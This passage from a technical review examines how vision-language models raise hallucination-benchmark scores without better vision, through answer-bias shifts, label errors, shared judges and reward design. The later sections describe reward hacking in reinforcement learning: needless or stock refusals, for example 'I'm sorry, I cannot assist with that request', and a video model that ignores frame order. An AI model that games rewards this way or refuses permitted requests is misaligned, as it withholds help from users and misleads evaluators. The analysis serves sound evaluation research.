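At an F1 of 0.806, naming another object raises expected F1 if its probability of being present is above about 0.40. If the model assigns a bicycle a probability of 0.45, naming it raises expected F1 to 0.815, although the bicycle is more likely to be absent than present. Naming it also worsens expected CHAIR-i from 0.194 to 0.253.

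The threshold is lowest for the weakest models and the hardest images. At an F1 of 0.5, a model raises its expected score by naming anything with a probability above 0.25, including guesses that will be wrong almost three times out of four. An explicit penalty for wrong answers can set a stricter threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues' model did not guess recklessly. With an F1 of about 0.80, it stood to gain from naming any object with a probability above 0.40, yet 93% of the objects it named were real. The KL penalty may have limited its guessing, or it may have had few candidates in the uncertain range. Longer training or a weaker penalty could lead to more guessing, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test either.

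## Yes-or-no tests and shifts in answer bias

POPE's evaluator chooses which objects to ask about, so a model cannot raise its score by leaving objects out. It can still raise its score without better vision by shifting its answers towards "yes" or "no". Half of POPE's correct answers are "yes", but LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL say "yes" to only 38% to 43% of the questions about MSCOCO images. For models like these, a general shift towards "yes" can correct more answers than it makes wrong.

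### How a lower threshold raises accuracy

The model gives a score to "yes" and another to "no". Call the difference between them the margin, *m*. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model answers "yes" whenever *m* is above zero. Adding a constant *b* to every margin lowers that threshold to −*b*. On a balanced test, accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy}(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(m > -b \mid \text{present}) + P(m \le -b \mid \text{absent})\big]$$

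As *b* grows, the first term rises and the second falls. Accuracy improves as long as more of the answers that flip to "yes" are about present objects than absent ones. The constant adds no information about any image, and the model ranks the questions in the same order as before.

Papers often publish only accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, but on a balanced test these are enough to recover both kinds of error. Let *a* be accuracy, *y* the share of "yes" answers, *t* the share of present objects that the model affirms and *f* the share of absent objects that it affirms. Then

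$$a = \frac{t + 1 - f}{2}, \quad y = \frac{t+f}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = a + y - \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad f = y - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without visual contrastive decoding (VCD), one of the decoding methods from the previous section. On POPE's random set of MSCOCO questions, the model with greedy decoding was 87.1% accurate and said "yes" 39.2% of the time. Because half the questions are about absent objects, it wrongly said "yes" to 0.392 − 0.871 + 0.5 = 2.1% of those. With VCD, it was 88.6% accurate and said "yes" 46.4% of the time, so the same calculation gives 7.8%. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, while wrong "yes" answers nearly quadrupled. In a set of 3,000 questions, the model with VCD said "yes" to about 130 more present objects and about 85 more absent ones.

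The same calculation explains why VCD helped on some sets and hurt on others. All figures are percentages, without VCD and then with it.

| Question set | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1 → 88.6 | 76.3 → 85.0 | 2.1 → 7.8 |
| MSCOCO, popular | 85.8 → 86.2 | 76.2 → 85.0 | 4.6 → 12.6 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 83.6 → 81.9 | 76.2 → 85.0 | 9.0 → 21.2 |
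| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 → 78.0 | 84.9 → 91.3 | 23.1 → 35.3 |

The three MSCOCO sets use the same questions about present objects, so the gain from those questions is almost 9 points in each. The loss from questions about absent objects grows as those objects become more plausible, and in the adversarial set it exceeds the gain.

Yin and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that extra "yes" answers help a model that says "yes" too rarely and harm one that says it too often. This fits the GQA set, where the model answered "yes" to 54% of the questions before VCD, but it does not fit every case. Another contrastive method, SID, lowered accuracy on the popular MSCOCO set from 85.8% to 85.1%, although the share of "yes" answers rose only from 40.4% to 45.1%. The change in accuracy depends on which answers flip, and the overall share of "yes" answers is only a rough guide to that.

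### Why contrastive decoding pushes towards "yes"

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VCD, a method designed to cancel language habits. Like SIRA, VCD computes the token scores twice and subtracts one set from the other, but its second pass uses a noisy copy of the image, which should make the model rely on those habits and hallucinate. Two related methods degrade the second pass differently. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention.

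The noisy copy turned out to have a different effect on POPE. With it, LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to only 28.2% of the random questions and was right 76.7% of the time. By the formula above, it affirmed 1.5% of the absent objects, fewer than with the clear image. The noise made the model overlook objects, and it did not make it invent more of them. (The matching figures for SID must contain an error. A model that says "yes" 23.6% of the time on a balanced test can be at most 73.6% accurate, but the paper lists 79.0%.)

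Subtracting scores that lean towards "no" moves the answer towards "yes". Suppose the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", is −0.5 with the clear image and −2.0 with the noisy one. With the subtraction strength α set to 1, VCD doubles the clear margin and subtracts the noisy one. This gives 2 × (−0.5) − (−2.0) = 1.0, which flips the answer from "no" to "yes". The same numbers could occur whether a bench is half hidden or absent, so the new answer could be right or wrong.

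### Two sham methods and a hidden switch to greedy decoding

To test whether a shift towards answering "yes" could explain the published gains, Yin and colleagues built two methods that are not designed to reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, which lowers the threshold for answering "yes". The table gives accuracy on the random MSCOCO set under greedy decoding.

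| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-Chat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| SID | 87.9 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| Prompt to say "yes" | 87.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| "Yes" on close calls | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 |

Forcing a "yes" on close calls beat VCD on all three models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it also answered "yes" for fewer absent objects than VCD did (4.6% against 7.8%) and for almost as many present ones (83.8% against 85.0%). On the adversarial GQA set, it lowered accuracy more than VCD did, from 80.9% to 76.4%.

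The choice of baseline is a second source of apparent gains. The main experiments in the VCD paper used direct sampling, in which the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked about a cell phone that was not there, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it answers correctly every time, while sampling wrongly answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. On the random MSCOCO set, greedy decoding was 3.5 points more accurate than sampling.

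VCD includes a "plausibility constraint" that discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, usually a tenth. A tenth of 91.2% is 9.1%, so the constraint discards "yes" here and leaves only the right answer, without using the noisy image. When Yin and colleagues added the constraint alone to sampling on the adversarial GQA set, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for full VCD. On the random MSCOCO set, the constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.8 points and full VCD by 4.2. Full VCD also produced more "yes" answers there (46.4%, against 39.8% for the constraint alone), so the push towards "yes" could account for the rest of its gain.

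The VCD, ICD and SID teams do not appear to have published a direct reply to the critique. The closest thing to a defence is an earlier result in the supplement to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations*, which reports that VCD helped LLaVA-1.5 under every decoding strategy tried, including greedy. But that test used POPE's random set, where extra "yes" answers lower the score the least.

Some later work accounts for this problem. *BTS* (2026) cites the critique and proposes a contrastive correction that applies only under certain conditions. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers alongside accuracy and F1. But an even balance is a weak safeguard on its own. Forcing "yes" on close calls brought LLaVA-1.5-7B to 50.1% "yes" answers on the adversarial MSCOCO set. Accuracy stayed at 83.6%, while the share of absent objects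 it affirmed rose from 9.0% to 16.5%. Reporting *t* and *f* separately would reveal this change.

### Contrastive decoding in captions

A push towards "yes" cannot help when the model writes a caption, so captions can be used to check the POPE results. Yin and colleagues found that under greedy decoding, CHAIR-s rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two newer models as well. The table gives CHAIR-s in percent. VCD and SID used sampling with the usual constraint.

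| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model, and the constraint alone beat VCD each time. SID did slightly better than the constraint on LLaVA-1.5-7B but clearly worse on the other two. When the team replaced VCD's adjustments on LLaVA-1.5-7B with random numbers of similar size, CHAIR-s fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. These comparisons do not include recall, so some of the differences could come from how much each method makes the model mention.

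### Do the corrections depend on the image?

If a sham matches a method's score, that score is poor evidence that the method works, but the method could still do something useful that the score doesn't isolate. Bendre and colleagues therefore examined VCD's correction on each question separately, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. The model had wrongly answered "yes" to 257 of the questions, and VCD pushed 96.5% of those answers further towards "yes".

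They then removed the image-specific part of the correction by replacing VCD's shift on each question with its average over all questions. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%. The best single constant shift reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for SID, the best of the three contrastive methods. They chose that constant using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a small advantage that the average shift does not have.

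Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding carries no signal about hallucination. The evidence for this is strong for VCD, but the conclusion goes too far for SID. On average, SID raised the margin by 3.11 when the object was present and by 1.61 when the model had hallucinated it. SID pushed both groups towards "yes", but the larger increase for present objects means it did separate the groups to some extent.

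*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four contrastive methods and found that their effects on yes-or-no answers differed. VCD and SID increased yes answers for both present and absent objects. AvisC, which alters the image information inside the model, increased yes answers for present objects (76.0% against 74.4%) but reduced them for absent ones (7.0% against 8.1%). Moving the threshold for answering yes cannot produce AvisC's pattern, because it changes both rates in the same direction. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding can, because it removes random errors of both kinds.

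The multiple-choice part of CONCOR avoids both explanations. For each of 2,000 MSCOCO images, the model chooses among five objects, only one of which is present, so it cannot favour "yes". The team compares the scores before any plausibility constraint applies. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 71.1% of the time without a contrastive method, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. When the team tripled α, AvisC rose to 87.2% and VCD fell to 63.3%.

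ICD's gain did not carry over to InstructBLIP-7B, where accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.7%, whereas AvisC raised it to 71.3%. Yin and colleagues' claim that contrastive decoding does not mitigate hallucination thus holds up well for VCD, but SID and AvisC seem to contain some real information about which objects are present. POPE accuracy would not reveal the difference between SID and AvisC, which scored 84.7% and 84.5% in the CONCOR comparison.

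### Wrong labels reward wrong answers

The calculations so far assume that POPE's labels are correct. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (Lin, Niu et al., 2024) reports errors in them, such as a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) later re-annotated the benchmark's 500 MSCOCO images for *RePOPE*, with two people agreeing on each label.

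| POPE's answer | Label correct | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Many wrong "yes" labels involve something similar or related to the object in the question, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or a keyboard and mouse marked as a laptop. Wrong "no" labels mostly concern details that annotators missed, such as people behind glass. Ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. RePOPE corrects the errors and drops the ambiguous questions.

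Of the objects that POPE lists as present, 9.3% are not in the image, so a model with perfect vision would affirm at most 90.7%. InternVL2.5-26B affirmed 93.5%. At least about 40 of its 1,402 "correct" affirmations must therefore have been false, even if it was right in every ambiguous case. It ranked first of 17 open models by average F1 on POPE and tenth on RePOPE. InternVL2.5-78B, which said "yes" less often, moved from twelfth place to second.

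The label errors also affect the VCD results. PaliGemma-3B answered "yes" for 77.3% of the objects POPE labels as present, about the same share as LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding. It had 340 misses under POPE's labels, but only about 157 remained under RePOPE's. Many of LLaVA's apparent misses could likewise be correct or debatable answers, and some of the 130 present objects that VCD seemed to recover may not be in the images. Scoring VCD on the corrected labels would show how many.

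Now suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model on questions made from such labels. Suppose also that, among photographs with a keyboard and mouse but no laptop, the labels claim a laptop 60% of the time. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to "yes", the average training loss on these photographs is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

This is smallest at *p* = 0.6. Under greedy decoding, the model would then answer that there is a laptop every time. It might correctly detect that there is none, but it has learned how annotators use the word "laptop". Because wrong "yes" labels are over five times as common as wrong "no" labels in POPE, training on labels with the same errors would also make "yes" more likely in general. Both changes would raise the model's score on a test with the same errors.

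Wrong labels matter more as scores approach the maximum. On the random set, a model with perfect vision that also matched every ambiguous label would be about 95.2% accurate, and InternVL2.5-26B already scores 94.7%. About 370 of the 3,000 questions have a wrong or ambiguous label, and one point is only 30 questions, so a small improvement may reflect only closer agreement with the annotators. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty.

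On RePOPE, which has corrected labels, the three best models still score close to the maximum, with average F1 scores of 94.1% or 94.2%. Neuhaus and Hein therefore recommend adding tests with absent objects that are harder to rule out, such as DASH-B.

### Masked objects in training images

POPEv2 uses POPE's question with altered images. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues, most of whom also created POPE, took 500 images from MSCOCO's 2017 training split, which developers commonly use to train vision-language models. They covered one object in each image with a black rectangle and had people check that it was no longer visible. The model gets the same question about both the original and masked images.

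| Model | "Yes" when the object is visible (%) | "No" when it is masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 | 66.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 | 64.2 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" for about half of the masked objects, and adding VCD raised its share of correct "no" answers by only 0.2 points. In the Qwen2-VL family, the largest model did worst on the masked images.

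Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to training bias, meaning that the models rely on associations from their training data. A model could also say "yes" because a laptop is a sensible guess when there is a rectangle on someone's lap where a laptop would be. In the study's appendix, they repeat the test as a control on images from MSCOCO's validation split, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen in training. LLaVA-1.5 scored higher on those images, so familiarity with the images seems to make the errors more common, at least for this model.

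To locate the problem, the team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect dogs from LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal activations. On 177 photographs with the dog masked, a probe on the final layer was right on 94.9%, compared with 80.8% for the model's own answers. They concluded that the information is in the model's activations but gets lost in the language-modelling head, the component that turns activations into token scores. But the right answer was "no" for all 177 photographs, so some of the gap could come from the model's tendency to answer "yes".

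Their remedy, Obliviate, retrains only that head. The model captions its training images again, and the retraining makes the passages with invented objects less probable. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of correct "no" answers on masked images from 49.0% to 84.2%. The share of "yes" answers across the whole test fell from 73.2% to 48.9%, which means that the model affirmed 82.0% of the visible objects, down from 95.4%. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.1%, but subtracting a constant from every margin could also help a model that starts with such a strong bias towards "yes".

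The caption results give some idea of how much changed besides the yes-or-no answers. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object fell substantially, from 46.7% to 34.7%. However, Obliviate uses CHAIR's method of finding invented objects to choose what to unlearn, and the comparison does not include coverage. For Qwen2-VL-72B, correct "no" answers on masked images rose from 64.2% to 90.4%, while the share of descriptions with an invented object barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. The training seems mainly to have made that model more likely to answer "no".

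## Automatic rewards and AI judges in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's answers without improving its vision. Developers need to score thousands of answers, so they usually use a script or another AI model.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of reward affects vision-language models. They trained open Qwen3-VL models at four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters.

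In the main task, each item pairs an image with a request, and the model should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. A larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, labelled every item as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response. The models first learned to imitate such responses through supervised fine-tuning, then trained with reinforcement learning on 649 items with clear labels. The test had 320 clear items, 239 of them benign.

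The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

### Three rewards for one task

The simplest reward, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the item's label and on whether a script finds a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" in the response.

| Label | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
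|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Suppose the model assigns probability *p* to an item being risky and treats it as benign otherwise. Refusing then earns 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) on average, and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing has the higher expected reward when *p* exceeds 1/3. Of the 649 training items, 36% were risky. A model that ignored both the image and the request would therefore gain an average of 0.12 points per item by always refusing and lose 0.12 by always answering.

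A deduction of 0.01 points per word favours refusals further. If an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes eight, refusing has the higher expected reward once *p* reaches 0.23. Yao and colleagues deliberately made the rewards lopsided to see how they would affect training.

The answer-aware reward shrinks these payoffs and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference response:

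$$k = 3\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference words that appear in the response}}{\text{all reference words}}}$$

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points. A needless refusal shares few words with a helpful reference, so it misses most of this bonus. The reward still does not depend on the image.

The evidence-aware reward keeps the keyword bonus and adds a check on visual details. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B listed the visible objects, people and actions in each image, about 19 entries on average. A response gains up to 0.75 points for naming things on this list. It loses up to 1.6 points, depending on how many of its content words appear in neither the list nor the reference. If the list leaves out a real lamp post, the reward penalizes mentioning it as much as inventing one. A model can also earn points by naming listed objects that have nothing to do with the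 request.

### What counts as hacking

A separate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses. It received the image, the request, the label and the reference response. Its instructions define hacking as ignoring the request, refusing needlessly, falling back on a stock refusal, or otherwise looking safe at the expense of being useful. Two rates follow from its verdicts:

$$\text{reward hacking rate} = \frac{\text{responses judged as hacking}}{\text{all responses}}$$

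$$\text{newly rewarded failure rate} = \frac{\text{hacking responses whose reward rose}}{\text{all responses whose reward rose}}$$

"Rose" means the response earned a higher training reward than the same model's response from before reinforcement learning. The judge also scored both responses from 0 to 10, and the "worse rate" is the share of items on which this score fell.

The definition of hacking does not mention invented visual details, so the hacking rate on this task mostly measures needless refusals rather than hallucinations.

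Yao and colleagues use the newly rewarded failure rate to test whether reinforcement learning created the failures or left old ones uncorrected. Suppose the judge finds hacking in 40 of 100 responses, and the reward rose on 60 items, including 27 of the 40 hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 27/60, or 45%, which is higher than the overall hacking rate of 40%, so the reward rose disproportionately on hacked responses. Yao and colleagues found this pattern under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, at 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, and concluded that training creates failures.

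That conclusion is too strong for the definition, because the rate doesn't account for whether the earlier response was already a failure. If a model replaces a long refusal with a short one, the per-word deduction gives the new refusal a higher reward. The refusal then counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the earlier response also failed. The worse rate avoids this problem by comparing the two responses directly.

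### Better rewards and larger models

The table gives the hacking rates on the 320 clear items, in percent.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Model size and the choice of reward both affect how much a model hacks its reward. With the outcome-only reward, most of the improvement from increasing size came by 8 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the answer-aware reward hacked slightly less than a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the outcome-only reward.

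At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward made 54.9% of responses worse, but the judge classified only 18.3% as hacking. At least a third of responses therefore got worse in ways that the definition of hacking does not cover. The average score fell by 0.64 points at this size and by 0.98 at 2 billion parameters.

The answer-aware reward raised the average score at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses got worse, as did 35% to 42% of the smaller models' responses.

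Adding ambiguous items to training and testing raised the 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, 30.6% under the answer-aware one and 36.7% under the evidence-aware one. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewards, and the outcome-only reward does favour refusing ambiguous requests. But the ambiguous items were also added to the test, so part of the increase may come from harder test items.

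The basic finding also held on questions about charts. A reward for correct formatting alone rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value.

Another experiment compared training algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", whatever the image showed, and at most 1 point for anything else. With GRPO, hacking rates were between 48% and 53% across models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, they were 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a relative of GRPO that sets different limits on each update, the rate was 67.2% in the smallest model and 45.5% in the largest.

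Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But in the smallest model, GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so it may seem robust only because it optimised the reward less in the same amount of training. Comparing it with the other methods at equal reward would show whether it does less damage for the same gain.

### Keyword checks compared with a judge

The keyword check of visual evidence made hacking slightly more common. At 2 billion parameters, the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, which is about seven more responses out of 320 and well within sampling error. But the rate rose at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, so a small harm is more likely than not.

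Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword lists with a judge, this time on the chart questions. The judge rated each response as grounded in the image (+1.0 points), partly grounded (+0.25) or not grounded (−1.0). Hacking fell to 8.5%, from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward. They say they changed only the verifier, and conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable and otherwise does harm.

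The two experiments differed in both task and grading. Deciding whether to refuse a dangerous request has little in common with reading a chart, and the judge's single grade replaced two separate keyword terms. The paper tested only two of the four combinations of task and grader needed to separate their effects, leaving out the judge on the safety task and the keyword check on charts. It also does not describe the chart test set. If that set had 320 items, like the safety test, a drop of 1.5 points would be about five responses.

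A bigger problem is that the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, graded chart responses during training and measured the hacking rate afterwards, according to both the appendix and the main text. The evaluation judge was separate from training only in the safety experiments, although another part of the appendix states that it played no role in training.

This is a direct case of coupling, because the same model judges responses in both training and evaluation. The two prompts differ, since one asks about grounding and the other about hacking. But if the judge tends to accept any response that quotes plausible numbers from an axis, training would make such responses more common, and the same model would accept them again in the evaluation. The drop to 8.5% could reflect better chart reading, a better fit to this judge, or chance. Human raters or a judge from another company could separate the first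 two explanations, as could accuracy on the chart questions, which have definite answers.

The comparison therefore only weakly supports the claim about reliable verifiers. The claim is still plausible, because a model can easily satisfy a keyword list.

### How much a related judge can inflate a score

Experiments on text-only models give some idea of how large the effect of a shared judge can be. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs, using those three original models as judges.

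Call two of the teachers A and B. Let *W*<sub>AA</sub> be how often A's student wins when A judges, and *W̄*<sub>A</sub> the same student's average win rate over both judges. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-\bar W_A}{\bar W_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-\bar W_B}{\bar W_B}\right)$$

The score was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers. If the two students were equally good, this score means each won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

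The effect was not universal. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama had a score near zero with both student models tested (Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), and every large score involved Gemini. It also shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge | 19.3 to 22.3 |
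| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8 |

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Much of the bias seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing did not help in a separate test against human verdicts, so rewriting answers is not a dependable remedy.

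Leakage also depends on the kind of training. It dropped to 5.2% when the teachers only picked the better of two answers and the student learned from these choices through DPO. This setup is the closest match to Yao and colleagues' chart experiment, in which the judge graded responses but wrote none of them. The result suggests a modest bias, though the improvement in that experiment was also modest. Reinforcement learning may leak more than a single round of DPO, since the model keeps writing new responses and learning which ones the judge accepts.

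### LLaVA-RLHF and MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues introduced MMHal-Bench, a benchmark scored by GPT-4, in the same paper as LLaVA-RLHF, a vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learned from human comparisons, not from GPT-4. However, GPT-4 had written the 150,000 dialogues used to train the original LLaVA, so LLaVA models had learned to imitate the model that would later score them. This kind of training caused the most leakage in the text experiments. It could distort comparisons with models from other families, but it should matter less between versions of LLaVA.

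Sun and colleagues saw reward hacking in their early experiments. Their reward model was built from a vision-language model that itself misread images, so it often missed hallucinations. They therefore gave the reward model extra text, such as five human captions of the image, and added a length penalty. They call this method Factually Augmented RLHF.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. On LLaVA-Bench, a general test, GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one it wrote from a text description.

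| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | POPE F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's own data | 81.0 | 1.3 | 76.0 |
| Plus yes-or-no questions from VQA v2 | 30.4 | 2.0 | 82.0 |
| Plus three human-annotated datasets, including VQA v2 | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Or factually augmented reinforcement learning | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 7 points but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. Sun and colleagues explain that the model had learned to give longer answers, which the reward model scored higher and GPT-4 may also score higher. The factual text and the other changes then raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1.

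But training on yes-or-no questions alone had already brought the MMHal-Bench score to 2.0, while the LLaVA-Bench score fell sharply to 30.4. The likely reason is that this model answered in a word or two, which left little room for hallucination but made the answers less useful. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench, and recommend reporting both tests. The differences are also small for a test with 96 questions. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of an average is about 0.2.

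LLaVA-RLHF with 13 billion parameters scored 2.53, compared with 1.11 for the original model. But the questions were designed to make that original model fail, so almost any changed version of it would probably have done better. The score of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 1.55 to 2.05.

### Models that judge their own answers

Some methods from 2026 avoid outside judges by having a model check its own work. They rely on the model being more accurate when it checks for an object than when it describes an image. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B may invent a clock in a description and then correctly answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, deleted every invented object that the model denied when asked. This cut the share of descriptions with an invented object from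 49.0% to 36.0%.

Their training method, OSCAR, uses the same ability. It explores many continuations of a description, sentence by sentence, and has the model estimate whether each sentence mentions something that is not in the image. OSCAR then uses the best and worst descriptions as preference pairs for DPO. After three rounds, 27.6% of descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B contained an invented object, and for the 13-billion-parameter version the share fell from 44.8% to 5.4%.

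The name "self-calibration" is somewhat misleading, because the reward also depends on MSCOCO's labels. A gate uses a synonym dictionary to match the objects in a finished description to those labels. If any object is missing from the labels, the reward for the finished description is zero. This is almost the same test that CHAIR-s applies.

After one round with only the model's own verdicts, 45.6% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 44.0% with only the gate and 32.0% with both. The model's own judgement achieved little without the labels. On AMBER, which has its own images and object lists, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions with any invented object (Hal) fell from 31.2% to 17.2%, but coverage also fell, from 49.6% to 45.7%.

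Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner example of self-judging in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*. They had each model mark phrases from its own descriptions as supported or hallucinated, then trained a small reward model on these judgments. The small model scores each phrase as the large model writes. If the score is too low, the method tries other opening words or a stronger correction. The method does not change the large model's weights and needs no object labels.

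For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this cut the AMBER CHAIR score from 7.8% to 3.9% and coverage from 51.0% to 48.2%. By the rough calculation used earlier for CHAIR-DPO, correct mentions fell by about 5% and false ones by more than half. The reward didn't use AMBER's script, so this result is better evidence than OSCAR's CHAIR scores. However, a model that checks its own descriptions can't catch a mistake it repeats while checking. If it mistakes a shadow for a bench both times, it will be rewarded for mentioning the bench.

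### A video model that ignores the order of frames

A reward can also make a model rely less on visual input without changing how often it refuses or how much it mentions. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. To see whether the model used the video, Xu shuffled the frames and recorded how often its answer stayed the same.

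At first, 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same after the shuffling. This figure jumped to 91% between about the 16th and 24th training steps, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve. The test questions came from outside the training data, so memorised answers cannot explain the jump.

Xu then subtracted a penalty, λ, whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after the shuffling. The table gives the results after the scores had levelled off, as percentages of all test questions. Its last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

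| λ | Answer unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

The penalty and the test use the same frame shuffling, and on that measure the penalty worked as intended, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu interprets this to mean that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and the penalty removed the inflated part.

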